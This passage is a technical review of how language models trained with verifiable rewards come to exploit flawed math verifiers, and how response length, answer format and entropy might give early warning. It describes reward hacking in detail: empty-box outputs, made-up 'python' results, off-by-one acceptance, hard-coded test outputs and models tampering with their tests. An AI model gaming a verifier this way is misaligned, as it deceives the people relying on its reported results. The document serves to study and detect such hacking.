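# Drift in response length, answer format and output entropy as early signs of math verifier exploitation

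## How math answers are checked and what a training run records

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at a math problem, and a checker compares each final answer with a stored reference answer. The training algorithm then makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. The method became popular with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models. The reward takes little compute and needs no human labelling, and people have widely assumed that it is hard to game.

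That assumption fails when the checker accepts some wrong answers and the model can learn to write them. Training then rewards those answers, and the reward curve rises much as it would if the model were getting better at math. A run can also log simple properties of the model's output, such as its length and where the final answer appears, and these might change before the damage is done. Whether they do depends on the details of the training loop.

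### One training step

The language model being trained is usually called the *policy*. Each training step begins with a batch of problems, each paired with its reference answer. The training code puts every problem in a prompt that also specifies a response format. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) told the policy to put its reasoning between think tags and its final result inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a frame around a formula.

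The policy then writes several responses to each problem. Each response is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one problem form a *group*. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 problems per step, with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each step therefore produced 8,192 rollouts and up to 67 million tokens. A rollout that hits the limit before finishing counts as truncated and often contains no final answer.

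Next the checker, or *verifier*, finds the answer in the response. The rule-based verifier in Cai and colleagues' pipeline takes only the last boxed expression. It then tests whether that expression is equivalent to the reference answer, since the same number can be written as 1/2 or 0.5. The reward is normally 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but some runs add other terms. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes two common ones, a point for enclosing the reasoning strictly in think tags and a scaling that gives shorter correct responses a higher reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

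A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because on an easy problem every rollout earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore scores each rollout against its own group. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

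An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. With rewards of 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of the group accepted, each accepted rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each rejected one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If two of eight pass, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a lone accepted rollout on a hard problem is strongly reinforced whether or not the verifier was right to accept it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal. The GRPO variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* drops such groups.

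The last stage is the update, which changes the policy's parameters. Each token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the term

$$\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and the update raises the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts of the group and finally over problems. Here $w_{i,t}$ is the probability that the policy now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that token. The clip removes any gain from pushing this ratio beyond a narrow band (a typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2), so that one batch cannot move the policy too far. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces the whole text of an accepted rollout, including the sign-off and any stray second box, and a habit of layout can spread along with the answers it accompanies.

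The original objective also subtracts a penalty, the KL term, for moving away from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04, Cai and colleagues used 0.001, Huang and colleagues set it to zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the term out. Without it, the formula above has no term that keeps the length or layout of responses close to where they started.

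### One problem, three outputs

The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 consists of fifty pairs that each equal −1, so the answer is −50. Suppose the verifier is a second language model acting as judge, and the group has three rollouts.

- Output A pairs up the terms and ends with `\boxed{-50}`. The judge accepts it, correctly.
- Output B does the same work and ends with `\boxed{-100/2}`. The judge rejects it because the form differs from the reference. This is a *false negative*, a correct answer that the verifier rejects.
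- Output C miscopies the problem and then prints an empty box over and over. The judge accepts it. This is a *false positive*, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

Outputs A and B are illustrations, but C is a real output that Cai and colleagues recorded from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model. Their judging model accepted it.

The three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, which gives advantages of +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. The update pushes the policy away from a correct answer and towards empty boxes. The *training reward*, which comes from the verifier inside the loop, averages two thirds. The *oracle reward*, which a trusted checker would give to the same outputs, is 1, 1 and 0, which also averages two thirds. The two averages can therefore agree even when two of the three verdicts are wrong, because the false negative and the false positive cancel out. If the policy came to print empty boxes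 every time, the training reward would be 1 and the oracle reward 0. An *exploit* is a reproducible kind of output, like C, that earns false positives and is therefore reinforced by training. The *exploit share* is the fraction of a batch's rollouts that use the exploit.

In practice the oracle is often another model. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade fresh responses to 1,000 training problems at every checkpoint. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Those examples were ordinary answers, so the figure does not measure how well GPT-4o grades outputs that training has shaped to fool a judge.

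The false positive rate, $\rho^+$, is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the false negative rate, $\rho^-$, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi analyse the case where errors depend only on whether the answer is right. A correct answer then earns $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ more than a wrong one on average, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant offset. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, $J$ is 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. These random errors favour no particular style of wrong answer. An exploit needs an error that depends on a feature of the text that the policy can learn to produce, such as an empty box. The survey therefore mainly concludes that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate.

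### Which way verifiers err

A *rule-based verifier* is ordinary code. Huang and colleagues tested three. The one that ships with the training library verl mostly matches strings, while Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also parse LaTeX and so recognise more equivalent forms. Gupta and Joshi take their headline figures for math from these tests. Precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) was at least 0.99, and average recall (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) was 0.86 to 0.93. The usual error is therefore a false negative, in which the verifier rejects a correct answer. For example, one checker rejected 45° where the reference was π/4. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to natural language in the response or in the reference. Acceptance also depends on the checker's settings. In an audit in the survey, four configurations of common checkers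 accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference.

The precision figure may not hold throughout a run, because precision depends on how often the policy is right. A checker that accepts 1 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of correct ones has a precision of 0.99 when half the rollouts are correct. When only one in twenty is correct, as can happen on hard problems early in a run, the same checker's precision is 0.83. Rule checkers also have some false positives that a policy could reproduce. The same audit found a rule checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

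A *model-based verifier* is a language model that reads a response and judges whether it is correct. These verifiers tend to accept too many answers. On 500 outputs for MATH-500, a standard test set, Cai and colleagues counted 168 false positives and 81 false negatives for a model-based verifier. A rule checker had no false positives and 52 false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report the 168 as 33.6 percent, which is a share of all 500 outputs. The 81 false negatives were correct answers, so at most 419 outputs were wrong, and the model-based verifier accepted at least 40 percent of the wrong ones.

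Judges did better in other measurements. The general-purpose judges that Huang and colleagues tested, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, had a precision of at least 0.94 on the outputs of a strong reasoning model. The difference is probably due to the outputs, since a strong model writes few empty boxes. When the same researchers kept only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, the judges' average precision fell to between 0.66 and 0.84. Learned verifiers also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In one study in the survey, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

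How easily a judge is fooled also depends on whether it reasons before giving a verdict. Generative judges do, and text in the answer can steer that reasoning. When Huang and colleagues tested judges with deliberately bad answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted one type 77.9 percent of the time. xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier that gives a verdict without reasoning first, accepted at most 1.1 percent of any of six representative types.

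A *hybrid verifier* runs the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to a judge model. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this raised recall by about 3 points and the trained policy's benchmark average from 55.0 to 57.3, but increased training time by 25.7 percent. It offers little protection against false positives, because the rules send nearly all wrong answers to the judge, and any answer the judge accepts is counted as correct. When the researchers fine-tuned the judge, it became more accurate on the kinds of answer in the labelled set, but the policy moved on to other kinds, and after about 450 training iterations the training reward diverged from the oracle reward.

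Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates have this weakness because they are measured on a fixed set of outputs, while the outputs a verifier checks during training keep changing.

### What a run can log

Grading every rollout with a trusted model would expose an exploit directly, but it would take several thousand model calls per step. A run can compute the statistics in the table for every rollout at every step without a trusted checker or reference answers, because they use only text and probabilities that the training loop already produces.

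| Statistic | What it counts | What it costs to log |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed-answer count | Boxed expressions in a rollout; often the share of rollouts with none, one or several | A text search over a response that the verifier scans anyway |
| Position of the answer tag | How far into the response the marker of the final answer appears, in tokens or as a fraction of the length | The same search, plus a division |
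| Text after the answer | Tokens or characters between the end of the final answer and the end of the response | A subtraction, once the search has found the answer |
| Length quantiles | Tokens per rollout at, say, the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles of the batch | A sort of numbers that the trainer already holds |
| Truncation rate | Share of rollouts that the token limit cuts off before they finish | One comparison per rollout |
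| Token entropy | Average uncertainty of the policy's next-token distribution over the text it sampled | No extra model call, but a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position, and some memory |

Entropy is the only quantity in the table that takes noticeable extra computation, and the update already does most of the work, because computing the probability of each sampled token also yields the full distribution. The verdicts are also available, so a run can compute any of these figures separately for accepted and rejected rollouts with almost no further computation. A figure split this way is a *reward-conditioned statistic*.

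All six are limited because they measure the shape of an output and not its correctness. Output C above would stand out because it has dozens of empty boxes. But if a policy exploited the checker that accepts errors of one on large numbers, and learned to answer 12,346 where the reference is 12,345, it would still write one box in the usual place with the same number of digits. The format statistics would stay flat, and length and entropy would change only if the reasoning changed too.

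The statistics also change when nothing is wrong. A new format reward shifts the position of the tags, and a lower token limit raises the truncation rate. A lasting change that is not caused by an exploit is *benign drift*. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting an oracle reward alongside the training reward and not relying on entropy to judge a run's health.

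## How an exploit spreads and how much warning it can give

An exploit usually starts as a few odd outputs among hundreds of ordinary ones. How much warning they give depends on how fast they become more common, and a short calculation gives a first estimate.

### The growth equation

Suppose the policy has two ways of responding. With probability $q$ it writes the exploit, and otherwise it writes something else. Let $\Delta$ be the exploit's reward advantage: the rate at which the verifier accepts exploit outputs, minus the rate at which it accepts the others. The batch's mean reward already includes the exploit's contribution, so an exploit output beats that mean by only $(1-q)\Delta$. If training makes each kind of output grow in proportion to its current share and to its margin over the mean, then

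$$\frac{dq}{dt} = r\,q(1-q), \qquad r = \eta\Delta$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use it to describe GRPO and compare the algorithm to natural selection.

The solution is an S-shaped curve along which the log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, rise by $r$ at every step. With $r = 0.1$, the exploit's share of the batch takes about 23 steps to grow from 0.1 to 1 percent, 24 more to reach 10 percent and another 22 to reach 50 percent, so it stays below 10 percent for about two thirds of that time.

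The rate $r$ depends on how often the policy passes without the exploit. Under GRPO, an exploit that is still rare and always passes has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-a)/a}$, where $a$ is the fraction of other outputs that the verifier accepts. This advantage is 3 when the policy otherwise passes 10 percent of the time and one third when it passes 90 percent. The same exploit should therefore spread about nine times faster on the harder problems, and $r$ should fall as the policy gets better at math.

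Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, set up the two-behaviour case in a real language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. On a certain set of questions, Alice answered correctly and Bob refused. They then ran reinforcement learning on those questions, rewarding only correctness. The share of Alice answers went to 1, although the reward did not depend on the name.

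The equation needs an assumption about the update. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) obtains it from the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much the output probabilities change. Plain gradient ascent starts more slowly. If the log-odds are the parameter being trained, the slope of the mean reward is $q(1-q)\Delta$, and turning a change in log-odds into a change in $q$ brings in the factor $q(1-q)$ a second time:

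$$\frac{dq}{dt} = r\,[q(1-q)]^2$$

Rad and colleagues derive the same squared factor for GRPO. When an exploit makes up 0.5 percent of outputs, this factor makes its growth about 200 times slower. The growth slows because a policy gradient weights its updates by the policy's own probabilities, so a rare output gets little reinforcement, as *OpenSpiel* (2019) mentions in describing a library for learning in games. A language model follows neither form exactly, because its outputs share parameters and its optimizer rescales the gradient.

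In both forms, a share of exactly zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can reweight behaviours the starting model already has but cannot create new ones. An exploit that does spread does not always spread to the whole batch. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could tamper with the code that tested them. Hacking peaked at about 60 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model that learned it through reinforcement learning alone, and at about 96 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model that needed fine-tuning first.

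### When the mean reacts and when the tail reacts

Suppose a batch has 1,024 rollouts, honest responses average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, exploit responses are 10 tokens long, and $r$ is 0.1 per step. The standard error of the batch mean is $300/\sqrt{1024}$, or 9.4 tokens, so an alarm set at three standard errors requires a drop of 28 tokens. Each percentage point of exploit share lowers the mean by 5.9 tokens, so the alarm goes off when exploits make up about 4.8 percent of the batch.

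The number of accepted answers under 30 tokens changes much sooner. When the exploit accounts for 0.5 percent of the batch, there are about five such answers, compared with the none expected in a normal batch.

| Exploit share | Steps before half the batch is lost | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69 | About one accepted answer under 30 tokens per batch |
| 0.5% | 53 | About five such answers; the mean is 3 tokens lower |
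| 4.8% | 30 | The mean is 28 tokens lower, three standard errors |
| 50% | 0 | The mean has fallen to 305 tokens |

The tail count thus gives 23 more steps of warning than the mean. Its advantage is larger when the exploit starts slowly. Under the squared equation with the same $r$, the tail count would trigger an alarm about 1,840 steps before the mean, and half the batch would be lost about 260 steps after the mean's alarm.

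The standard error assumes that rollouts are independent, but rollouts for the same problem tend to have similar lengths. With 128 problems, eight rollouts each and a correlation of 0.5 within a group, the standard error roughly doubles. Mean length then reacts only once 10 percent of rollouts use the exploit, 22 steps before half the batch does. Grouping also affects the count of short answers. Five short answers to one problem may only mean that the problem is easy, so it helps to count the distinct problems they come from.

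Counting very short answers also works only if honest answers are almost never that short. If honest lengths follow a lognormal distribution, fewer than one in a billion falls below 30 tokens. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put about 3 percent there, or 29 rollouts in every batch. Developers therefore have to measure the lower tail for each run before training changes it. The exploit in this example is also easy to spot because its outputs are so short. If they had 550 tokens, the mean would not move by 28 tokens until the exploit filled 56 percent of the batch, and there would be no group of very short answers to count.

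### Planted verifier errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the exploit is known in advance. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and box the result. One line of code can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could plant an error in the training verifier and still compute the oracle reward at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started near 20 percent correct and reached about 90 percent with a clean verifier.

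One planted error made the verifier accept wrong answers within a fixed percentage of the correct value. Another made it accept any output that contained a chosen word. For comparison, the verifier in some runs accepted wrong answers at random. The table gives the final accuracy of single attempts on 500 new problems.

| Verifier in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.6% | 93.5% |
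| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Under the relative-error trigger, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then passed, which left little to learn from, and training plateaued. The worked example takes more than 50 steps to go from 0.5 percent to half the batch. The exploit probably started at a higher rate here, since near misses are a common kind of arithmetic error.

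The two words led to different results because each came with a different way of answering. Outputs with "Certainly" began with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. Outputs with "python" contained a short program followed by a made-up result. For the sum above, one such output boxed −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637. The reward reinforced this whole pattern, and the policy stopped calculating. In the printed examples, both kinds of output end with a single boxed number, so counting boxes would have detected neither the plateau nor the collapse.

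Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $k$:

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{y_i \in S_k} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would have if the oracle gave the rewards. In a group of four with two correct answers, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A pattern found only in the correct answers has $C = 1$, one found only in the wrong answers has $C = -1$, and one found in one correct answer and one wrong answer has $C = 0$.

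To test the measure, the researchers sampled 10,240 outputs from the untrained OLMo model and picked three-token phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model trained on it repeated the prompt over and over, and its oracle reward ended at 0.02. "To the result" appeared in 12.1 percent of outputs and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and the oracle reward of its model plateaued at 0.68. In some of the collapsing runs, responses were so long that the runs hit a four-hour limit, so an exploit can raise length as well as lower it.

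One case did not follow the growth equation. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9 percent of outputs and always earned full reward, yet the policy stopped writing it and reached an oracle reward of 0.89. The phrase's conditional advantage was −0.14. Its $\Delta$ was positive at the start, so the equation predicts growth. Training on correct answers, which seldom contained the phrase, seems to have reduced its frequency faster than its own reward could increase it. The equation assumes that the exploit is independent of everything else the policy learns, which may not hold in a shared network.

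Other results fit the equation better. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs only half the time, the policy did not exploit the error, and training looked almost normal. This is likely because honest accuracy soon passed 50 percent, which made $\Delta$ negative. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python", so training had no such outputs to reinforce.

Egashira and colleagues also planted a length-dependent error by having the verifier accept any output whose length fell within a certain interval. Most of these runs were just delayed versions of clean training, with a false positive rate below 0.3, though wider intervals raised the rate to around 0.5. The policy most exploited intervals near 300 tokens, which is roughly the average length that clean training converges to. Exploiting those intervals would therefore leave the average length looking normal to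 a monitor.

False negatives did less harm, even when they were extreme. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though late. In these runs, the form of the output changed clearly even though the verifier accepted no wrong answers.

The planted errors are simpler than those of a real verifier, and the task is plain arithmetic. In this setting, three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model produced broadly the same three outcomes: delay, plateau and collapse. The starting error rate did not predict which outcome would follow. Halving the accepted interval, so that it lay on only one side of the true answer, lowered the initial false positive rate but made the outcome worse.

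### Acceptance can rise with correctness while hacks spread

In the "Certainly" runs accuracy improved for a while with an exploit in place. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this can happen. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p$ be the share of all outputs that pass and $h$ the share of passing outputs that are hacks. Correctness is then $p(1-h)$, and it falls exactly when

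$$p\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks displace correct answers among the outputs that pass. The right side is the gain from passing more often. For example, if a policy passes half the time and 30 percent of its passes are hacks, it is right 35 percent of the time. If its pass rate rises to 80 percent and the hacked share of passes rises to 50 percent, it is right 40 percent of the time. Its accuracy has gone up even though hacks went from 15 to 40 percent of all outputs.

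Moya and colleagues simulated this in contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems where they could set the starting hacked share. With a starting share of 0.5, correctness fell throughout the recorded interval. With 0.3, it rose and then fell. With 0.1, correctness and reward both rose. An exploit can therefore be well established before accuracy starts to fall, even if a perfect oracle measures accuracy, so monitoring the exploit itself gives an earlier warning.

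A hack and a correct answer both earn a reward of 1. In the replicator equation, two behaviours with equal rewards keep a constant ratio, so hacks could displace rejected outputs but not correct ones. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under plain gradient ascent, among equally rewarded behaviours, the one that starts out more common gains on the others. Moya and colleagues find the same in their simplest case, a softmax over three outcomes (correct, hack and rejected), where hacks gain on correct answers whenever hacks are already more common.

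For a general policy, the analysis splits the growth of the hacked share into two parts. *Hack bias* is never negative, because hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the passing outputs, so a larger share increases the pressure towards hacks. *Correctness-to-hack leakage* can have either sign. It is positive when the change that separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. If it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks, which would explain why a phrase like "Let me verify" dies out despite its reward.

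The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. They first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, its answers to test prompts passed the verifier 99.4 percent of the time but were correct only 2.2 percent of the time. Because the exploit was common and easy to find, the result shows how far pass rate and accuracy can separate, but not how likely they are to separate.

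The paper also proves a limit on detection. Two worlds could have the same verifier, but in one every accepted answer is correct and in the other some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it produces the same responses, rewards and gradients in both. An alarm computed only from that record, whether it tracks length, truncation, boxed answers or entropy, therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds.

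The proof does not rule out using outside knowledge. An alarm on accepted answers under 30 tokens works because people know that competition problems rarely have ten-token solutions. Spot checks by a trusted grader provide such knowledge more directly. When Moya and colleagues corrected the updates using correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, the same model ended at 95.2 percent correct.

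### Predicting when hacking takes over

If early growth follows a simple law, the hacking rate before training should predict when the exploit will take over. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) argues that reward hacking should be treated as a problem of training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites it for the finding that the initial rate helps predict timing. But in *SimHack*'s own data, from 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, the initial rate was a weak guide to timing.

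The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most of them, the model could write its own test function and have it count as the test. In the rest, the loophole check ran only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could hard-code those outputs. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Any claim about warning depends on this definition. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) dates onset from a lasting rise of five percentage points in the share of rollouts that hack. If that share starts near zero and grows at $r = 0.1$, this onset comes about 29 steps earlier.

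Some policies with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach onset, possibly because their hacking grew more slowly. In the growth equation, the time to reach half the batch is $\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}$, which is inversely proportional to the growth rate $r$ but depends only logarithmically on the initial share $q_0$. A policy that starts at 0.1 percent with $r = 0.1$ takes 69 steps, while one that starts at 1 percent with $r = 0.06$ takes 77.

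The training recipe changes $r$, and Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem all affected when hacking began. More rollouts could make it start earlier, probably because training finds a rare hack sooner. If one rollout in 10,000 is a hack, the first one appears after about 39 steps on average with batches of 256 rollouts, and after about 10 with batches of 1,024. Hacking also began earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in the run, where few correct answers compete with the hack.

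Onset varies a good deal by chance, even between runs of the same recipe. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues compared the median onset of five runs with that of five others, and the two differed by 23.5 percent on average. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability of a correct, hacking or other response for every problem and learns from past runs how each outcome changes the rest. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the larger model's median onset with a lower average error of 11.3 percent. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which would happen if none of its runs reached onset, since such runs count as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent.

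SimHack needs earlier runs with labelled hacks, so it can compare recipes for a known loophole but cannot reveal an unknown one. It also showed that the most common error is not always the one that spreads. On the problems with visible examples, ordinary faulty programs that passed the examples were fairly common at the start, but the much rarer hard-coded answers came to dominate.

### Estimating an exploit while it is still rare

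EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure the probability of an exploit before it appears in ordinary samples. Its method is importance sampling. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards the exploit, let the model finish, and count the successes. They then weight each success by how likely the model was to write those opening words unprompted:

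$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E(x_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i)}{g(y_i)}$$

Here $E(x_i)$ is 1 if completion $x_i$ exploits the checker and 0 otherwise, $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability of the opening $y_i$ under the model being studied, and $g(y_i)$ is its probability under the model that generated the openings. The researchers made that second model by fine-tuning a copy of the first on exploits that contained no reasoning, so that its reasoning would still resemble the original's.

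The test used gpt-oss-20b and programming problems whose checkers had deliberate flaws. The model learned to exploit these flaws through supervised fine-tuning on examples, not through reinforcement learning. Over the first 15 checkpoints, the estimated exploit rate was too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. At the first checkpoint, for example, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while plain sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Later estimates were too high. At checkpoint 76 the estimate was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability, while the measured rate was 0.35.

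The trend in the estimates was a better predictor than their level. The slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploits that would later exceed a 10 percent rate from those that would not (area under the curve of 1.00). EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy. There were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models trained on unrelated data, with only two from the model that was learning to exploit.

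The method missed early exploits because all its openings had the model reason about cheating. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. These looked like ordinary attempts whose code happened to pass a flawed test. By checkpoint 44, that share had dropped to 16.7 percent.

A reinforcement learning run has one advantage over this experiment: it already draws many samples. At the rate of 3 in 10,000 that importance sampling badly missed, batches of 1,024 rollouts would contain an exploit about every three steps. A plain count would register it, provided that the exploit leaves a sign that is being counted.

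## Length changes seen when a verifier is exploited

Nearly every training run already logs response length. In the clearest published case, it fell by 91 percent as the policy stopped writing solutions and gave only answers. In other cases it hardly changed, or the researchers did not plot it. The timing of a length change matters as much as its size when it is used as a warning, and whether the change comes early depends on which measure it is compared with. Training reward, oracle reward and benchmark accuracy can go wrong at different steps, and in some runs one of them never does.

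### One training problem, answered without working

The 91 percent fall comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which examines how a problem's difficulty affects what a policy learns from it. In one set of experiments, the researchers ran GRPO on a single problem at a time, filling every batch with copies of it. By default, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open math model. One problem was a geometry question whose solution needs two parallel lines, a labelled angle of 130° and a right angle. Some rollouts skipped the reasoning and gave only `\boxed{40}`, which the verifier accepted because 40 is the correct answer.

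Mean response length fell from 510.7 tokens at step 1 to 45.7 at step 58, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent on MATH-500, from 39.8 to 25.3 percent on the competition set AMC, and from 30.7 to 21.9 percent on the harder OlympiadBench. Two other benchmarks showed little change, one because its scores were near zero from the start. The researchers report that length collapsed before accuracy declined, and they recommend monitoring length during training. They do not say how many steps earlier it collapsed, but in a 58-step run the gap could be a few dozen at most.

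Some of that lead would appear even if length and accuracy had fallen in exact proportion. In the earlier worked example, an alarm on mean length needed a drop of 28 tokens, or 6 percent of the total fall in length here. A MATH-500 score based on one attempt per problem has a standard error of up to 2.1 points, so an alarm at three standard errors could need a drop of 6.4 points, or 39 percent of the total fall in accuracy. Length would trigger first because a batch gives a more precise estimate of it. This helps a monitor, but it does not show that the outputs shortened before the policy got worse at math.

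It is also unclear which problems the length curve describes, because the caption groups length with the evaluation metrics without identifying the problems. If they were copies of the training problem, a simple explanation for the order of events is that the policy first shortened its answers to the one question it was rewarded on, and the shortening later spread to the benchmarks.

Length probably did not change earlier than the training reward. If the policy seldom solves the problem except by giving a bare answer, reward rises and length falls in proportion to the share of bare answers. The rise in reward may even be easier to detect, but reward also rises in a successful run, so nobody would set an alarm on it.

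The oracle reward would have given no warning either, because a trusted checker that compares only final answers also accepts a bare 40. That answer is correct, so the gap between training reward and oracle reward would have stayed at zero while benchmark accuracy fell. The verifier ignores the working, and a drop in response length can reveal this kind of failure when an answer-only oracle cannot.

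Two features of GRPO help explain the speed. It strongly reinforces a pass that is alone in its group, as early passes tend to be here, because the paper classes a problem as hard if the starting model fails it in all eight attempts. GRPO's objective also averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging across rollouts, so each token of an accepted ten-token answer gets fifty times the weight of a token in an accepted 500-token solution. The paper's default KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, is evidently too weak to prevent such a collapse.

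The speed probably does not carry over to ordinary training. With the default batch of 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, the policy attempts the same question 59,392 times in 58 steps. In an ordinary run on the MATH dataset, those steps would be about one pass through the 7,500 training problems, with only eight attempts at this question. A policy that sees only one problem can memorise its answer. In a mixed run, bare answers would have to pass more often than worked solutions across many problems, which is unlikely unless the verifier also accepts wrong answers.

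Training on a single hard problem can help or harm the model. The researchers report ten such runs, and in three of them the policy never earned a reward. In the other seven, the training reward ended at 0.98 or higher. Four of those seven finished above the starting model's 64.0 percent on MATH-500, the best at 71.4 percent, and three finished below it, the worst at 48.0 percent. The final training reward was nearly the same whether accuracy rose or fell. Response length might have distinguished these runs, but the detailed curves cover only the harmful geometry problem. A fall in length is not conclusive by itself, because training on easy problems also shortened responses in this study without lowering average accuracy.

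Length would be less useful for another of the paper's harmful problems, in which a man takes nine pills a day for 14 days and the task is to find his total spending. The correct total is $574, but the reference answer is 41, the cost of a single day. A policy could earn the reward by leaving out the last multiplication, which would shorten the response by about a line. An oracle that relies on the reference answer would also miss this. One example is the GPT-4o grader that Huang and colleagues used, because its prompt supplies the reference answer and the grader judges only whether the extracted answer is equivalent.

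### Three runs with a fine-tuned judge

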